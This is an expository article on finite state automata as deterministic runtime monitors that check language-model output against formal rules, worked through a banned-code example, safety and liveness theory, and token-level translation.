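# Finite state automata as deterministic monitors of the text that language models generate

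## Token streams and finite automata

A finite state automaton is an abstract machine that reads a sequence of symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states according to a fixed table. Computer scientists have studied these machines since the mid-twentieth century, and text search tools and compilers still use them. An automaton can also monitor a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants. It reads the output as the model produces it and signals as soon as the text breaks a precisely defined rule.

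A company might connect an assistant to internal files that use codes such as K-07 and K-42, and want none of these codes to appear in any answer. The rule is that the assistant must never output "K-" followed by two digits. This rule is crude because it also forbids the harmless phrase "K-12 schools", in which "K-12" is the American term for kindergarten to twelfth grade.

### How a language model produces text

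A language model works in tokens, which are units of text, often parts of words. Its vocabulary is the finite list of tokens it can output. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens. Developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model, using byte-pair encoding. This method repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a large body of text and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) works through the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", and replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede". The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, while the vocabulary has grown from three entries to five.

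Real vocabularies are far larger. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, list vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens for OpenAI's early model GPT-2, 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3 and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 248,320 entries, and *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that its tokens average 4.35 bytes on English text, where a byte is roughly one letter.

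Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation*, with the temperature written in, token i has the probability

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A program then samples one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. It repeats this until it samples a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a maximum length.

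Suppose the text so far is "Use K-" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens, "42", "rations" and "9", with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The probability of "42" rises to 87 per cent at T = 0.5 and falls to 51 per cent at T = 2. It stays above zero at every positive temperature, because an exponential is always positive. Training can therefore make a forbidden code very rare, but plain sampling can still produce it. Baptista and colleagues make the same point about arithmetic: a model may seldom state that two times two is five, but no hard constraint prevents it. Removing the randomness does not help either, because as T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, in this case "42".

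The token stream is the sequence of tokens in the order the model generates them. Ordinarily, each token is final once the program has drawn it, so a monitor can read from left to right without returning to earlier tokens. Diffusion language models, which Baptista and colleagues also describe, instead operate on a whole sequence at once, so a left-to-right monitor would have to wait until the model had settled a stretch of text.

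Readers often receive the stream before it ends. OpenAI's developer interface returns an answer in one piece by default, but OpenAI's guide *Streaming responses* describes an option that lets a program display or process the beginning of an answer while the model generates the rest. In the guide's sample output, a joke arrives one word or punctuation mark at a time, as "Why", " don't", " scientists" and so on. OpenAI cautions that partial text may be harder to moderate, and it sends moderation scores only after the full output exists. By then a person may have read the text, or another program may have acted on it.

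### The definition of an automaton

Rabin and Scott (1959), in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, defined finite automata in nearly the form textbooks use today. They wanted a model closer to a physical computer than the Turing machine, the standard abstract model of computation, because nobody can say in advance how much memory a Turing machine will need. They pictured the automaton as a black box with a typewriter keyboard. Someone types a question symbol by symbol and presses an "end of question" button, and a light shows yes or no.

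Formally, a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, is a tuple (Q, Σ, δ, q0, F) with five parts:

- Q is a finite set of states.
- Σ, the alphabet, is the finite set of symbols that the machine can read.
- δ, the transition function, assigns to every pair of a state and a symbol exactly one next state.
- q0 is the start state, a member of Q.
- F is a subset of Q, the marked states. Most textbooks write "accepting states".

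The automaton is deterministic because the current state and the next symbol determine the next state through δ. The notation δ*(q, w) stands for the state that the automaton reaches from q after reading the string w, applying δ once per symbol. For the empty string ε, δ*(q, ε) = q. For a string w followed by a symbol a, δ*(q, wa) = δ(δ*(q, w), a). The automaton recognises w when δ*(q0, w) is in F, and its language is the set of all strings that it recognises.

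A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton recognises. The word "regular" comes from the logician Stephen Kleene, whose theorem about "regular events" Rabin and Scott took up. In modern terms, the regular languages are exactly the sets of strings that can be described by a regular expression, the kind of search pattern that many text editors accept. The pattern for the company's codes is K-[0-9][0-9], with any text before and after it.

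A marked state can represent either wanted or forbidden text. Luan and colleagues use automata to describe output that they want, so their marked states belong to well-formed strings. (In their work, the smallest DFA for valid email addresses has 43 states, and the one for web page colour codes has 1,309.) For a prohibition, it is simpler to mark the state reached when the text has broken the rule. The language of the automaton is then the set of all forbidden texts.

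### The rule as a table

The K- rule needs five states. In q0, the text so far does not end in anything that could begin a code. The machine is in q1 when it has just read "K", in q2 after "K-", and in q3 after "K-" and one digit. The prohibited state, q4, is the only marked state. The alphabet is every character the assistant can print, but the machine treats all digits alike and all irrelevant characters alike, so the table can group the characters into four kinds: "K", "-", digits, and everything else.

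| Current state | Reads "K" | Reads "-" | Reads a digit | Reads anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0: no progress | q1 | q0 | q0 | q0 |
| q1: just read "K" | q1 | q2 | q0 | q0 |
| q2: just read "K-" | q1 | q0 | q3 | q0 |
| q3: "K-" and one digit | q1 | q0 | q4 | q0 |
| q4: prohibited | q4 | q4 | q4 | q4 |

The bottom row makes q4 absorbing, which means the machine stays there whatever comes next. Once the assistant has printed a code, no later text can undo it. Rules whose violations cannot be undone are called safety properties. The table also matches characters exactly, so a lower-case "k" falls under "anything else", as does a long dash in place of the hyphen.

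On the text "Use K-42 now" the machine starts in q0 and then makes twelve moves, one per character.

| Character | start | U | s | e | space | K | - | 4 | 2 | space | n | o | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State afterwards | q0 | q0 | q0 | q0 | q0 | q1 | q2 | q3 | q4 | q4 | q4 | q4 | q4 |

After reading "Use K-4", the automaton is still in a permitted state. It enters the prohibited state, q4, when it reads the next character, "2". In "K-9 unit", it reaches q3 at the "9" and returns to q0 at the space. In "K-12 schools", it enters q4 at the "2", before it reads the word "schools".

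A hand-written table most easily goes wrong in the column for "K". From every state except q4, reading "K" leads to q1. In "K-4K-42", for example, the machine is in q3 after reading "K-4". The second "K" ends that failed attempt at a code, but it may also begin a new one. If the table sent the machine to q0 here, it would stay there while reading "-42" and miss the code. The same mistake in the row for q1 would make the machine miss the code in "KK-42".

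A DFA for the K- rule needs at least five states. This follows from a theorem of Anil Nerode's that Rabin and Scott present. Two beginnings of a text are equivalent if every possible continuation gives the same result for both, either forbidden or permitted. A language is regular exactly when the beginnings fall into finitely many classes under this relation, and the number of classes is the smallest number of states that a DFA for the language can have. The K- rule has five classes, one for each state. With nothing added, only a text in q4 is forbidden. Adding "2" makes a text in q3 forbidden but not one in q0, q1 or q2. Adding "42" separates q2 from q0 and q1, and adding "-42" separates q1 from q0.

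The theorem also shows that finite automata cannot recognize some sets of strings. One example is the set of strings in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. Two closing brackets complete "((" but not "(((", and three complete "(((" but not "((((". The same holds at every depth of nesting, so each depth forms its own class. The set is not regular because an automaton would need infinitely many states to distinguish these classes.

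The K- machine needs very little memory. A program that runs it has to store only the current state, one of five, and can discard the text however long the answer grows. Rabin and Scott imagined the one-way machine this way, with symbols coming in from a keyboard and no permanent record of them. They also showed that a finite automaton that can move back and forth over its input recognises nothing that a one-way automaton cannot, so a monitor of this kind loses no power by reading the stream only once.

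But the table reads characters and the model emits tokens, so a working monitor has to translate between the two. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) describes the same mismatch for grammars, which define sets of character strings. Schaeffer and Koyejo note that one string can also have many tokenizations. For example, the model might produce "K-42" as "K", "-", "42" or as "K-", "4", "2".

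### From recogniser to monitor

Rabin and Scott's black box gives one output, after the button is pressed. It becomes a monitor if we read its output after every symbol. Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) start from the Moore machine, an automaton that attaches an output to each of its states, and treat the DFA as the special case with the two outputs 0 and 1. On "Use K-42 now", the output is 0 from the start through the "4" and 1 from the "2" onwards. While the assistant is still writing, a 0 does not certify that the finished text will contain no code, because a code can still follow from any of the states q0 to q3. For this undecided case, Bollig adds a third verdict, a question mark, to "true" and "false".

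A monitor reads the output as the model produces it and evaluates the text so far, in this case by checking whether the automaton has entered the prohibited state. An output classifier is a trained model that scores how likely a text is to violate a policy, and the operator compares that score with a threshold.

The use of automata to monitor running systems comes from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that checks a single run of a system against a formal rule. The field took its name from a workshop in 2001, and some of its early tools came out of NASA's Ames Research Center, where Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu worked on software for spacecraft and rovers. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) reduces the task to deciding whether a given word, the record of what the system did, belongs to a given language. Bollig contrasts this with model checking, which explores every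 state of a model of the system in advance. A runtime monitor needs no such model and works even on a black box, which is useful for a neural network whose possible outputs nobody can list. In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Willard and Louf (2023) brought finite automata into the sampling loop. They treated text generation as a series of moves between an automaton's states and used the current state to decide which tokens the model could produce next.

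## Rules that can be checked from the beginning of a text

A monitor checks text while the model is still writing it, so it can report a violation with certainty only if nothing the model writes later could repair it. The K- rule meets this condition because later text can't remove a code that has already been written. Many other sensible rules don't, such as a rule that every answer must end with a disclaimer, since the model could still add one to an unfinished answer.

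### Bad prefixes and safety properties

Let a rule be the set P of texts that it permits. A text here is usually finite, but it may also be infinite, since a model could in principle go on for ever without producing its end-of-sequence token. A finite string u is a bad prefix for P if no text that begins with u is in P:

u is a bad prefix for P ⇔ uv ∉ P for every continuation v

The continuation may be empty, so u itself is forbidden as well. P is a safety property if every forbidden text has a bad prefix:

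P is a safety property ⇔ every w ∉ P begins with some finite bad prefix u

Most papers state these definitions only for infinite sequences, because runtime verification developed around controllers and servers that are meant to run indefinitely. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives definitions that cover both finite and infinite sequences, and these suit text better.

For the K- rule, the bad prefixes are exactly the strings that take the automaton to q4. Every forbidden text has a bad prefix that ends with the second digit of its first code, so the rule is a safety property. Any extension of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix, so q4 must be absorbing.

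Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, define a policy for monitors as a set of non-empty finite sequences that contains every extension of each of its members. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same requirement of model outputs up to a fixed number of tokens, so that a harmful response stays harmful whatever tokens follow. This is plainly true for a printed code, but it is a substantial assumption for judgements about meaning, since a false claim followed by "this is a common myth" may make an acceptable paragraph.

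### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce. It considers mechanisms that observe the steps of a running program and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and the security kernels of operating systems work this way, whereas compilers analyse a program's code in advance and can reason about all of its possible runs.

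Schneider first defined a policy broadly, as any criterion that sorts sets of possible runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. He then derived three restrictions from the information available to a monitor.

- **Single runs.** The monitor observes one run and has no access to the others that might have happened. Its policy must therefore be a test that each run passes or fails by itself.
- **No repair.** The monitor cannot know the future, and the program may stop at any moment. If a beginning fails the test, the monitor cannot let it through in the hope of a better continuation. Every continuation of a failed beginning must therefore fail too.
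- **Finite rejection.** A monitor that rejects a run does so after some finite number of steps. Every run that fails the test must therefore have a finite beginning that fails it.

By finite rejection, every forbidden run has a finite beginning that fails the test. Because repair is impossible, every continuation of that beginning also fails, so the beginning is a bad prefix. Since every forbidden run has one, the policy is a safety property. Mechanisms of this kind therefore cannot exactly enforce a rule that is not a safety property.

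A monitor that can only halt a program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's counterexample is the rule that no user may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a wait that has lasted too long can never become shorter. But the monitor cannot prevent the violation, because time keeps passing after the program halts. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

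Memory is another limit. Schneider allowed his automata infinitely many states, because some safety properties depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, the rule that a text must never close a bracket it has not opened is a safety property, since any beginning with more closing than opening brackets already breaks it, but no finite automaton can keep track of unlimited nesting. Schneider expected real security policies to need only modest storage. Amer and colleagues add that a monitor can stop every violation and nothing else if and only if some algorithm can decide which finite sequences are forbidden. A finite automaton is enough when those sequences form a regular language, as they do for a list of banned phrases, which the automaton checks in one step per symbol.

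Schneider called his machines security automata. A security automaton tracks all the states it could be in and rejects the run when none of them has a move for the next symbol. His first example, a policy against leaking files, forbids a program from sending a message after it has read a file. His diagram has two states and leaves out the forbidden move. In the notation used here, that move leads to a prohibited state.

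| Current state | FileRead | Send | Any other operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | File read | No file read yet | No file read yet |
| File read | File read | Prohibited | File read |
| Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

If a program sends a message, reads a file, does a calculation and tries to send again, the automaton stops it at the second Send, even if that message has nothing to do with the file. The same theory applies whether the symbols are operations, as here, or characters, as in the K- rule. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) applies this theory at the point where a system releases a model's text to the reader, and credits the basic idea to work on security automata and on later automata that can also edit the output.

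### Endings, answers and secrets

Suppose every answer must end with "This is not legal advice." The text "You can appeal." breaks the rule if the model stops there, complies once the model adds the disclaimer, and breaks the rule again if the model then adds another sentence. Every finite string can be extended into a permitted text, so the rule has no bad prefixes and is not a safety property. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) describes how a monitor that treats each unfinished sequence as complete may change its verdict when the next symbol arrives. The user can trust a reported violation only if the monitor looks for bad prefixes. Halting the model does not enforce the disclaimer rule, because it leaves a text with no disclaimer.

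A rule that the response must at some point contain the word "Answer:" has no bad prefixes either, because the word could always come next. Rules that no finite beginning can violate are liveness properties. The traditional slogan is that safety means nothing bad happens and liveness means something good eventually happens. The disclaimer rule is also a liveness property, but the "Answer:" rule differs from it because once the word appears, the rule is satisfied however the text continues. A beginning whose every continuation is permitted is a good prefix, and a rule is a co-safety property if every text that satisfies it has a good prefix.

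Every rule about infinite sequences is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Bowen Alpern and Schneider proved this in the 1980s, and *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a new, computer-checked proof. For example, "Answer the question without printing a code" combines a ban on printing codes, which is a safety property, with a requirement to answer, which is a liveness property. A monitor that can only halt the model can enforce the ban, but it cannot make the model answer.

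Secrecy also cannot be checked this way, but for another reason. Suppose a file contains either K-42 or K-43, and the answer must reveal nothing about which code it is. An assistant that writes "Hello" when the number is even and "Hi" when it is odd breaks the rule, although neither greeting contains anything forbidden. An assistant that always writes "Hello" complies. The same "Hello" can therefore leak the secret or not, and the only way to tell is to compare what the assistant would write for each code.

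This violates Schneider's restriction to single runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperties" for requirements like this one, which concern whole sets of runs. The standard temporal logics refer to only one run at a time, so *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced logics that can refer to several at once. A monitor that reads a single answer can at best enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy, for example by allowing only one fixed reply. The K- rule does not imply secrecy, because it permits both greetings.

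A length limit can turn a liveness property into a safety property. Suppose an answer must contain "Answer:" and may have at most 1,000 characters. The word has seven characters, so if it has not begun after 994, it no longer fits and the text so far is a bad prefix. Schneider describes the same change for access to a resource: "no one waits for ever" is not a safety property, but a maximum waiting time makes it one. The automaton must be larger because it now has to count characters. It needs up to 1,001 states for each of the seven stages of progress through the word (none, "A", "An" and so on), or about 7,000 states instead of eight.

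The model might also stop early, after ten characters and without an answer. The monitor can detect this if it treats the end-of-sequence token as one more symbol. Nothing can follow that symbol, so a text without "Answer:" becomes a bad prefix when it ends. Treating the token as a symbol also gives the disclaimer rule bad prefixes, but the monitor then detects a violation only at the last symbol, after a reader following the stream has seen the rest of the text.

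Neither device lets a monitor produce the missing words. The empty text complies with every safety property that permits any text, because any beginning of a permitted text is also permitted. Schneider gives the example of a seller who, after a customer has paid, may take no action other than providing the service. The automaton can block every other action but cannot make the seller act, and a guarantee that the customer receives the service is not a safety property.

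### Three verdicts

After reading a string u, Bollig's monitors give the verdict "violated" if every continuation of u breaks the rule, "satisfied" if every continuation complies, and "undecided" otherwise. Bollig proves that "violated" and "satisfied" are permanent, because every continuation of a string that extends u is also a continuation of u.

If the rule is already a DFA, a program can work out the verdict for each state in advance by following the arrows from that state to find every state the machine can still reach. The verdict is "violated" if all of those states are forbidden, "satisfied" if all are permitted, and "undecided" if there are some of each. In the K- machine, q4 is "violated" and the other four states are "undecided", so a monitor for this rule never reports "satisfied" while the model is writing.

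An undecided verdict may be temporary or permanent. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, calls a rule monitorable if every finite string has some continuation that leads to a definite verdict. A string with no such continuation is an "ugly" prefix, and a rule with even one ugly prefix is non-monitorable.

The standard example of a rule that a monitor can never decide is that every request must eventually be acknowledged, applied to a system that never stops. Whatever the system has done so far, it could still comply by acknowledging every request, or break the rule by making one more request and never acknowledging it. As Amjad and colleagues explain, no finite observation rules out either future, so the monitor reports "undecided" forever. Bauer gives a rule that requires event a at the first step and event b infinitely often from the second step on. If a is missing,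 the rule is broken immediately, but if a happens, the monitor enters a state from which it can never reach a definite verdict, which Bauer calls a "?-trap".

Researchers usually write such rules in linear temporal logic, or LTL, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G p means that p holds at every step from now on, F p that it holds now or at some later step, X p that it holds at the next step, and p U r that p holds until r does and that r eventually comes. Bollig classifies a number of small formulas over infinite runs, among them these:

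| Formula | Meaning | Safety | Co-safety | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G p | p always | yes | no | yes |
| F p | p at some point | no | yes | yes |
| X p | p at the next step | yes | yes | yes |
| p U r | p until r | no | yes | yes |
| F p ∨ G r | p at some point, or r always | no | no | yes |
| GF p | p again and again, for ever | no | no | no |
| FG p | p for ever from some point on | no | no | no |

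The formula F p ∨ G r, which requires that p eventually occurs or r always holds, shows that monitorable rules need not be safety or co-safety properties. After any beginning, p may still occur and prove that the rule is satisfied. But if r fails once and p never occurs, the run breaks the rule even though no finite beginning proves it.

Some of these formulas have a different meaning for texts that end. De Giacomo and Vardi point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013) that on a finite sequence GF p means only that p holds at the last position. The formula requires that, for every position, p holds there or at a later position, and the last position has no later one. The disclaimer rule has this form. It is the finite counterpart of a non-monitorable rule, and its verdict stays undecided until the text ends.

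Finite texts also make it harder to guarantee a verdict. Amjad and colleagues cite a result that, when sequences may stop at any point or continue forever, a monitor can always reach a definite verdict only for the rule that permits everything and the rule that forbids everything. The empty text is already a complete text, so the monitor would have to decide it before reading anything. That verdict would then apply to every text, because every text is a continuation of the empty one.

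One response is to add provisional verdicts. RV-LTL, a variant of the logic, replaces "undecided" with "presumably true" or "presumably false", depending on whether the sequence would satisfy the rule if it ended now. For the disclaimer rule, the verdict would be "presumably false" until the disclaimer appears, then "presumably true", then "presumably false" again if the model generates more text. Such verdicts may be useful in a log, but they don't justify blocking a text that is still being written.

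### From a list of phrases to an automaton

The simplest specification is a list of forbidden phrases. Aho and Corasick (1975), in *Efficient String Matching*, showed how to turn such a list into a machine that finds every phrase in a single pass. Their method made a Bell Laboratories program for searching library citations five to ten times faster.

The construction starts with a tree in which each phrase is a path from the root, with one symbol per step. Phrases with the same beginning share the first part of their path. For the words "he", "she", "his" and "hers", the tree has ten states. Each state where a word ends has that word as its output.

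When the next symbol fits no branch, the machine uses a failure function, which leads from each state to the one for the longest proper ending of the matched text that is also the beginning of some phrase. On the text "ushers", the machine ignores the "u", follows "s", "h", "e", and reports both "she" and "he". No word continues "she" with an "r", so the failure function leads to the state for "he". From there the machine follows "r" and "s" and reports "hers".

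Building the machine takes time proportional to the total length of the phrases. Reading a text of n characters takes fewer than 2n moves, however many phrases there are. Each failure move shortens the matched part by at least one character, and each character read lengthens it by at most one, so there cannot be more failure moves than characters. Aho and Corasick also describe a DFA version that works out all failure moves in advance and makes exactly one move per character.

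For the K- rule, the list contains the hundred codes from K-00 to K-99, 400 characters in all. The tree has 113 states: one root, one state for "K", one for "K-", ten for "K-" with one digit and a hundred for complete codes. A monitor only has to detect that some code has appeared, so the hundred final states can become a single prohibited state, leaving 14. The ten states with one digit all behave alike, and merging them gives the familiar five. The failure function also fills in the "K" column correctly. After "K-4", no code continues with "K", and neither "-4" nor "4" begins a code, so the machine falls back to the root and goes from there to the state for "K".

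Some phrases on a list of banned phrases can be redundant. "She" and "hers" both contain "he", so banning "he", "she", "his" and "hers" forbids the same texts as banning only "he" and "his". The smallest DFA for that ban has four states instead of ten.

### Regular expressions and the cost of determinism

Regular expressions can describe far more than lists, and they are usually compiled by way of a nondeterministic automaton. A state in this kind of automaton may have several possible next states for the same symbol, or none, and the automaton recognises a string if at least one sequence of choices leads to a marked state. This is convenient for the pattern K-[0-9][0-9], because the start state can loop on every character while each "K" also opens a second path that tries to match a code from there. If the characters that follow don't fit the pattern, that path has no next state and ends.

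A monitor must return one answer, so it has to follow all guesses at once. The subset construction, from Rabin and Scott's paper, does this by turning each set of possible states into one DFA state. After "K-4", the set contains the start state and the state "K- and one digit". If the next character is "K", the old guess fails and a new one begins from the start state. Only five different sets matter for this pattern, so the DFA is no larger than the nondeterministic machine.

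For other patterns, the DFA is much larger: a nondeterministic automaton with n states may need a DFA with as many as 2ⁿ states, and no general method can improve on this bound. An artificial example is the rule that a text must never contain two K's exactly ten characters apart. A nondeterministic automaton needs twelve states: the start state, ten to count the distance from a K that it guesses is the first of a prohibited pair, and the prohibited state. A DFA cannot guess, so its state must record which of the last ten characters were K's, because any of them could be the first of a prohibited pair. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, and the prohibited state brings the total to 1,025 states. For a distance of twenty, the nondeterministic automaton needs 22 states and the DFA needs 1,048,577.

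The state explosion affects the transition table more than the running monitor. A program can store the last ten positions as ten bits and compute the next set of states when needed, without writing out the full table. *Determinizing Monitors for HML with Recursion* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2016) argues for determinizing monitors in advance. A deterministic monitor has its next move ready for each symbol, whereas a nondeterministic one has to keep track of all its possible configurations, which can slow down the system it observes. The paper also finds that when monitors are written as expressions in a small process language, rather than as automata, determinizing them can increase their size doubly exponentially.

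### Rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic is often easier to read than a regular expression when a rule concerns order. De Giacomo and Vardi study LTL on finite sequences, known as LTLf. Its operators are the ones above, except that X p now also requires a next position to exist. If k, h and d mean that the current character is "K", a hyphen or a digit, the K- rule becomes

G ¬(k ∧ X(h ∧ X(d ∧ X d)))

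In words, no "K" is directly followed by a hyphen and two digits. Schneider's policy is G(read → ¬F send).

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, and *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) describes using this DFA directly as the formula's monitor. Some DFAs, however, have no equivalent LTLf formula. De Giacomo and Vardi explain that LTLf can express only the regular languages that a regular expression can describe with complement but without unrestricted repetition. For instance, it cannot require a text to have an even number of characters, which a two-state DFA can check. They propose an extension, linear dynamic logic on finite traces, that can express all regular languages and keeps the same complexity for the main reasoning tasks.

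In the worst case, the translation produces a DFA whose size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Building a nondeterministic automaton contributes one exponential, and making it deterministic contributes the other. Such a bound grows quickly, and 2 to the power 2⁵ is already more than four billion. *DeepDFA* (2026) notes that the automata are often quite small in practice. The K- formula, for example, yields five states.

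*Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) shows that formulas built only from operators about the past avoid one of the two exponentials, so their DFAs are exponentially smaller in the worst case. The K- rule is easy to state this way: the current and previous characters must never both be digits with "K-" directly before them. But converting an existing formula to this form takes a lot of computation, so the rule's author has to write it in terms of the past from the start.

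### Several rules at once

A company usually has more than one rule. Suppose it also wants to keep the project name "Orion" out of every answer. The DFA for that name has six states, one for each number of letters matched so far, from zero to five. A product automaton runs both DFAs on the same text, and each of its states combines one state from each DFA. The text breaks a rule as soon as either DFA reaches its prohibited state. Schneider notes that this enforces exactly the conjunction of the two rules.

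There are 5 × 6 = 30 pairs of states, but most of them never occur. A text cannot end in both "K-4" and "Ori", so whenever one machine has made progress, the other is in its start state. This leaves one state with no progress, three for the partial code and four for the partial name. Merging all the prohibited pairs into one state brings the total to nine. The Aho-Corasick construction produces the same nine states when applied to both rules together.

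A product automaton grows quickly when its rules track independent facts. Suppose there are ten rules of the form "once an answer has named this client, it must not name that client's competitor", and each name counts as a single symbol. Each rule needs three states, as Schneider's file policy does. The product automaton needs a state for each possible set of clients named so far, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, plus the prohibited one. Ten separate automata have only 30 states in total, and the monitor runs them side by side. Schneider recommends collections of small automata also because people find one large policy hard to understand.

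Bollig uses a product automaton with two components to obtain the three verdicts for an LTL formula. One component detects when the formula is certain to be satisfied, and the other detects when it is certain to be violated. At most one of these can happen, and the verdict is undecided as long as neither has.

### Checking the specification

Because the specification is a mathematical object, a program can check it for mistakes before the monitor reads any text. The simplest check, emptiness, tests whether an automaton recognises any string. The program searches the graph for a path from the start state to a marked state. If it finds no path to the prohibited state, the rule forbids nothing, perhaps because of a typing error. If the product of several rules has no reachable permitted state, the rules contradict each other. This would happen if the automata read the end-of-sequence token as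 a symbol and another rule required every answer to end with the file's reference code while the K- rule stayed in force.

Equivalence checking compares two versions of a rule. The program builds the product of the two automata and searches for a reachable pair of states in which one automaton forbids the text and the other permits it. Suppose an engineer writes the K- table by hand and mistakenly sends q3 to q0 on "K". The program searches at most 25 pairs to compare this table with an automaton compiled from the pattern K-[0-9][0-9]. It finds the error and returns a shortest text that exposes it, such as "K-0K-00". The same method can test a rule against a list of phrases the company wants to allow. If "K-12 schools" is on the list, the program reports the conflict before any user encounters it.

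These searches are fast for DFAs because the number of pairs is at most the product of the two sizes. They are harder for temporal formulas. De Giacomo and Vardi show that deciding whether an LTLf formula is satisfiable, is always true, or implies another is PSPACE-complete. Problems in this class need only a moderate amount of memory, but the known algorithms can take exponential time. Deciding whether an LTL formula is monitorable is at least as hard as any problem in this class, and Bollig reports an upper bound of exponential memory. A rule's author can still find out in advance whether a monitor could become permanently undecided, but the test may be slow.

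All of these checks compare one exact rule with another. They don't show whether a rule matches what its author intended. In Schneider's file policy, for example, the automaton works only if the symbol Send covers every way the program can send a message, including those deep in its code. To check a rule against its author's intent, Schneider suggests deriving consequences from the formal rule, trying it on particular scenarios and running it as a prototype. A security automaton can be run as it stands, so its author can test it on example texts with known verdicts before using it.

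## From characters to tokens

Because the K- automaton reads characters, a monitor that only watches the output can convert each new token to text and feed the characters to the automaton. This takes about four moves per token on English text, which is very little computation. Masking takes more, because it sets the probability of disallowed tokens to zero before the model samples. It therefore has to check every token in the vocabulary, which may hold 250,000 tokens. To avoid this, engineers translate the rule so that the automaton reads tokens.

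### The K- rule over six tokens

Suppose the vocabulary contains "K", "-", "K-", "-4", "42" and "2 is". To find where a token leads from a given state, start the character automaton in that state, run it through the token's characters and note where it stops. In symbols, T(q, w) = δ*(q, w), where w is the token's text. Luan and colleagues call T the token transition table. These are its columns for the six tokens:

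| Current state | "K" | "-" | "K-" | "-4" | "42" | "2 is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0: no progress | q1 | q0 | q2 | q0 | q0 | q0 |
| q1: just read "K" | q1 | q2 | q2 | q3 | q0 | q0 |
| q2: just read "K-" | q1 | q0 | q2 | q0 | q4 | q0 |
| q3: "K-" and one digit | q1 | q0 | q2 | q0 | q4 | q4 |
| q4: prohibited | q4 | q4 | q4 | q4 | q4 | q4 |

The token "2 is" is harmless after "K-", because "K-2 is" has only one digit. After "K-4", the token's first character completes the forbidden code "K-42", and three more characters follow. Because the model emits whole tokens, a monitor cannot stop the output between the "2" and the space.

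The table records this violation only because q4 is absorbing. If the automaton reported a code and then went on searching, as the original Aho-Corasick machine does, the space would return it to its start state, and the entry for q3 and "2 is" would not show the violation. Anyone who builds a table from such a machine has to check every state the machine passes through, not just the last.

Few tokenizers merge text across a space, but tokens that cross other boundaries are common. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) gives the example of a single token in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma models that consists of a full stop, a quotation mark, a closing bracket and a comma.

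### One text, many splits

Real vocabularies also contain the single characters "4" and "2". With these added, the model can write "K-42" in five ways:

- "K", "-", "4", "2"
- "K-", "4", "2"
- "K", "-4", "2"
- "K", "-", "42"
- "K-", "42"

A text of n characters has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ splits, so the number would be eight if "K-4", "-42" and "K-42" were tokens too.

An operator who bans the token sequence "K-", "42" misses four other token sequences that spell the same code, "K-42". Banning all five still isn't enough, because the sequence "K", "-4", "2 is" also produces the code but contains none of the five. Its last token extends past the end of the code. A token such as "OK-" causes the same problem at the beginning.

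The token table gives the same result however the model divides the text, because reading one string and then another takes the automaton to the same state as reading both joined together. The sequence "K-", "42" takes it through q2 to q4, and the sequence "K", "-4", "2 is" takes it through q1 and q3 to q4.

A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, called the canonical split. Models train mostly on canonical splits, but sampling can still produce others. In *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction*, Cognetta and Okazaki (2025) show how to build automata that accept only canonical splits, for byte-pair encoding and for another common method that always takes the longest matching token. They argue that a system that constrains a model's output to a pattern should allow only canonical splits, because the model learned mostly from them.

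The same restriction would be a mistake for a monitor unless something else stops the model from producing other splits, which a finite automaton can do in principle. In *Finitely Verifiable Segmentation*, Nidhögg (2026) pairs each byte of a text with a bit that marks whether one token ends there and another begins. With the tokens "ab" and "b", the longest-match split of "bab" is "b", "ab", so its bits are 1, 0, 0. An automaton reading these pairs can check whether a proposed split is the tokenizer's own, both for longest-match tokenizers and for byte-pair encoding.

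But the automaton can be very large. Cognetta and Okazaki's version for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 6,400 states and 173 million transitions, and takes up 4.5 gigabytes, or 450 megabytes when compressed. The K- table handles every split without the automaton.

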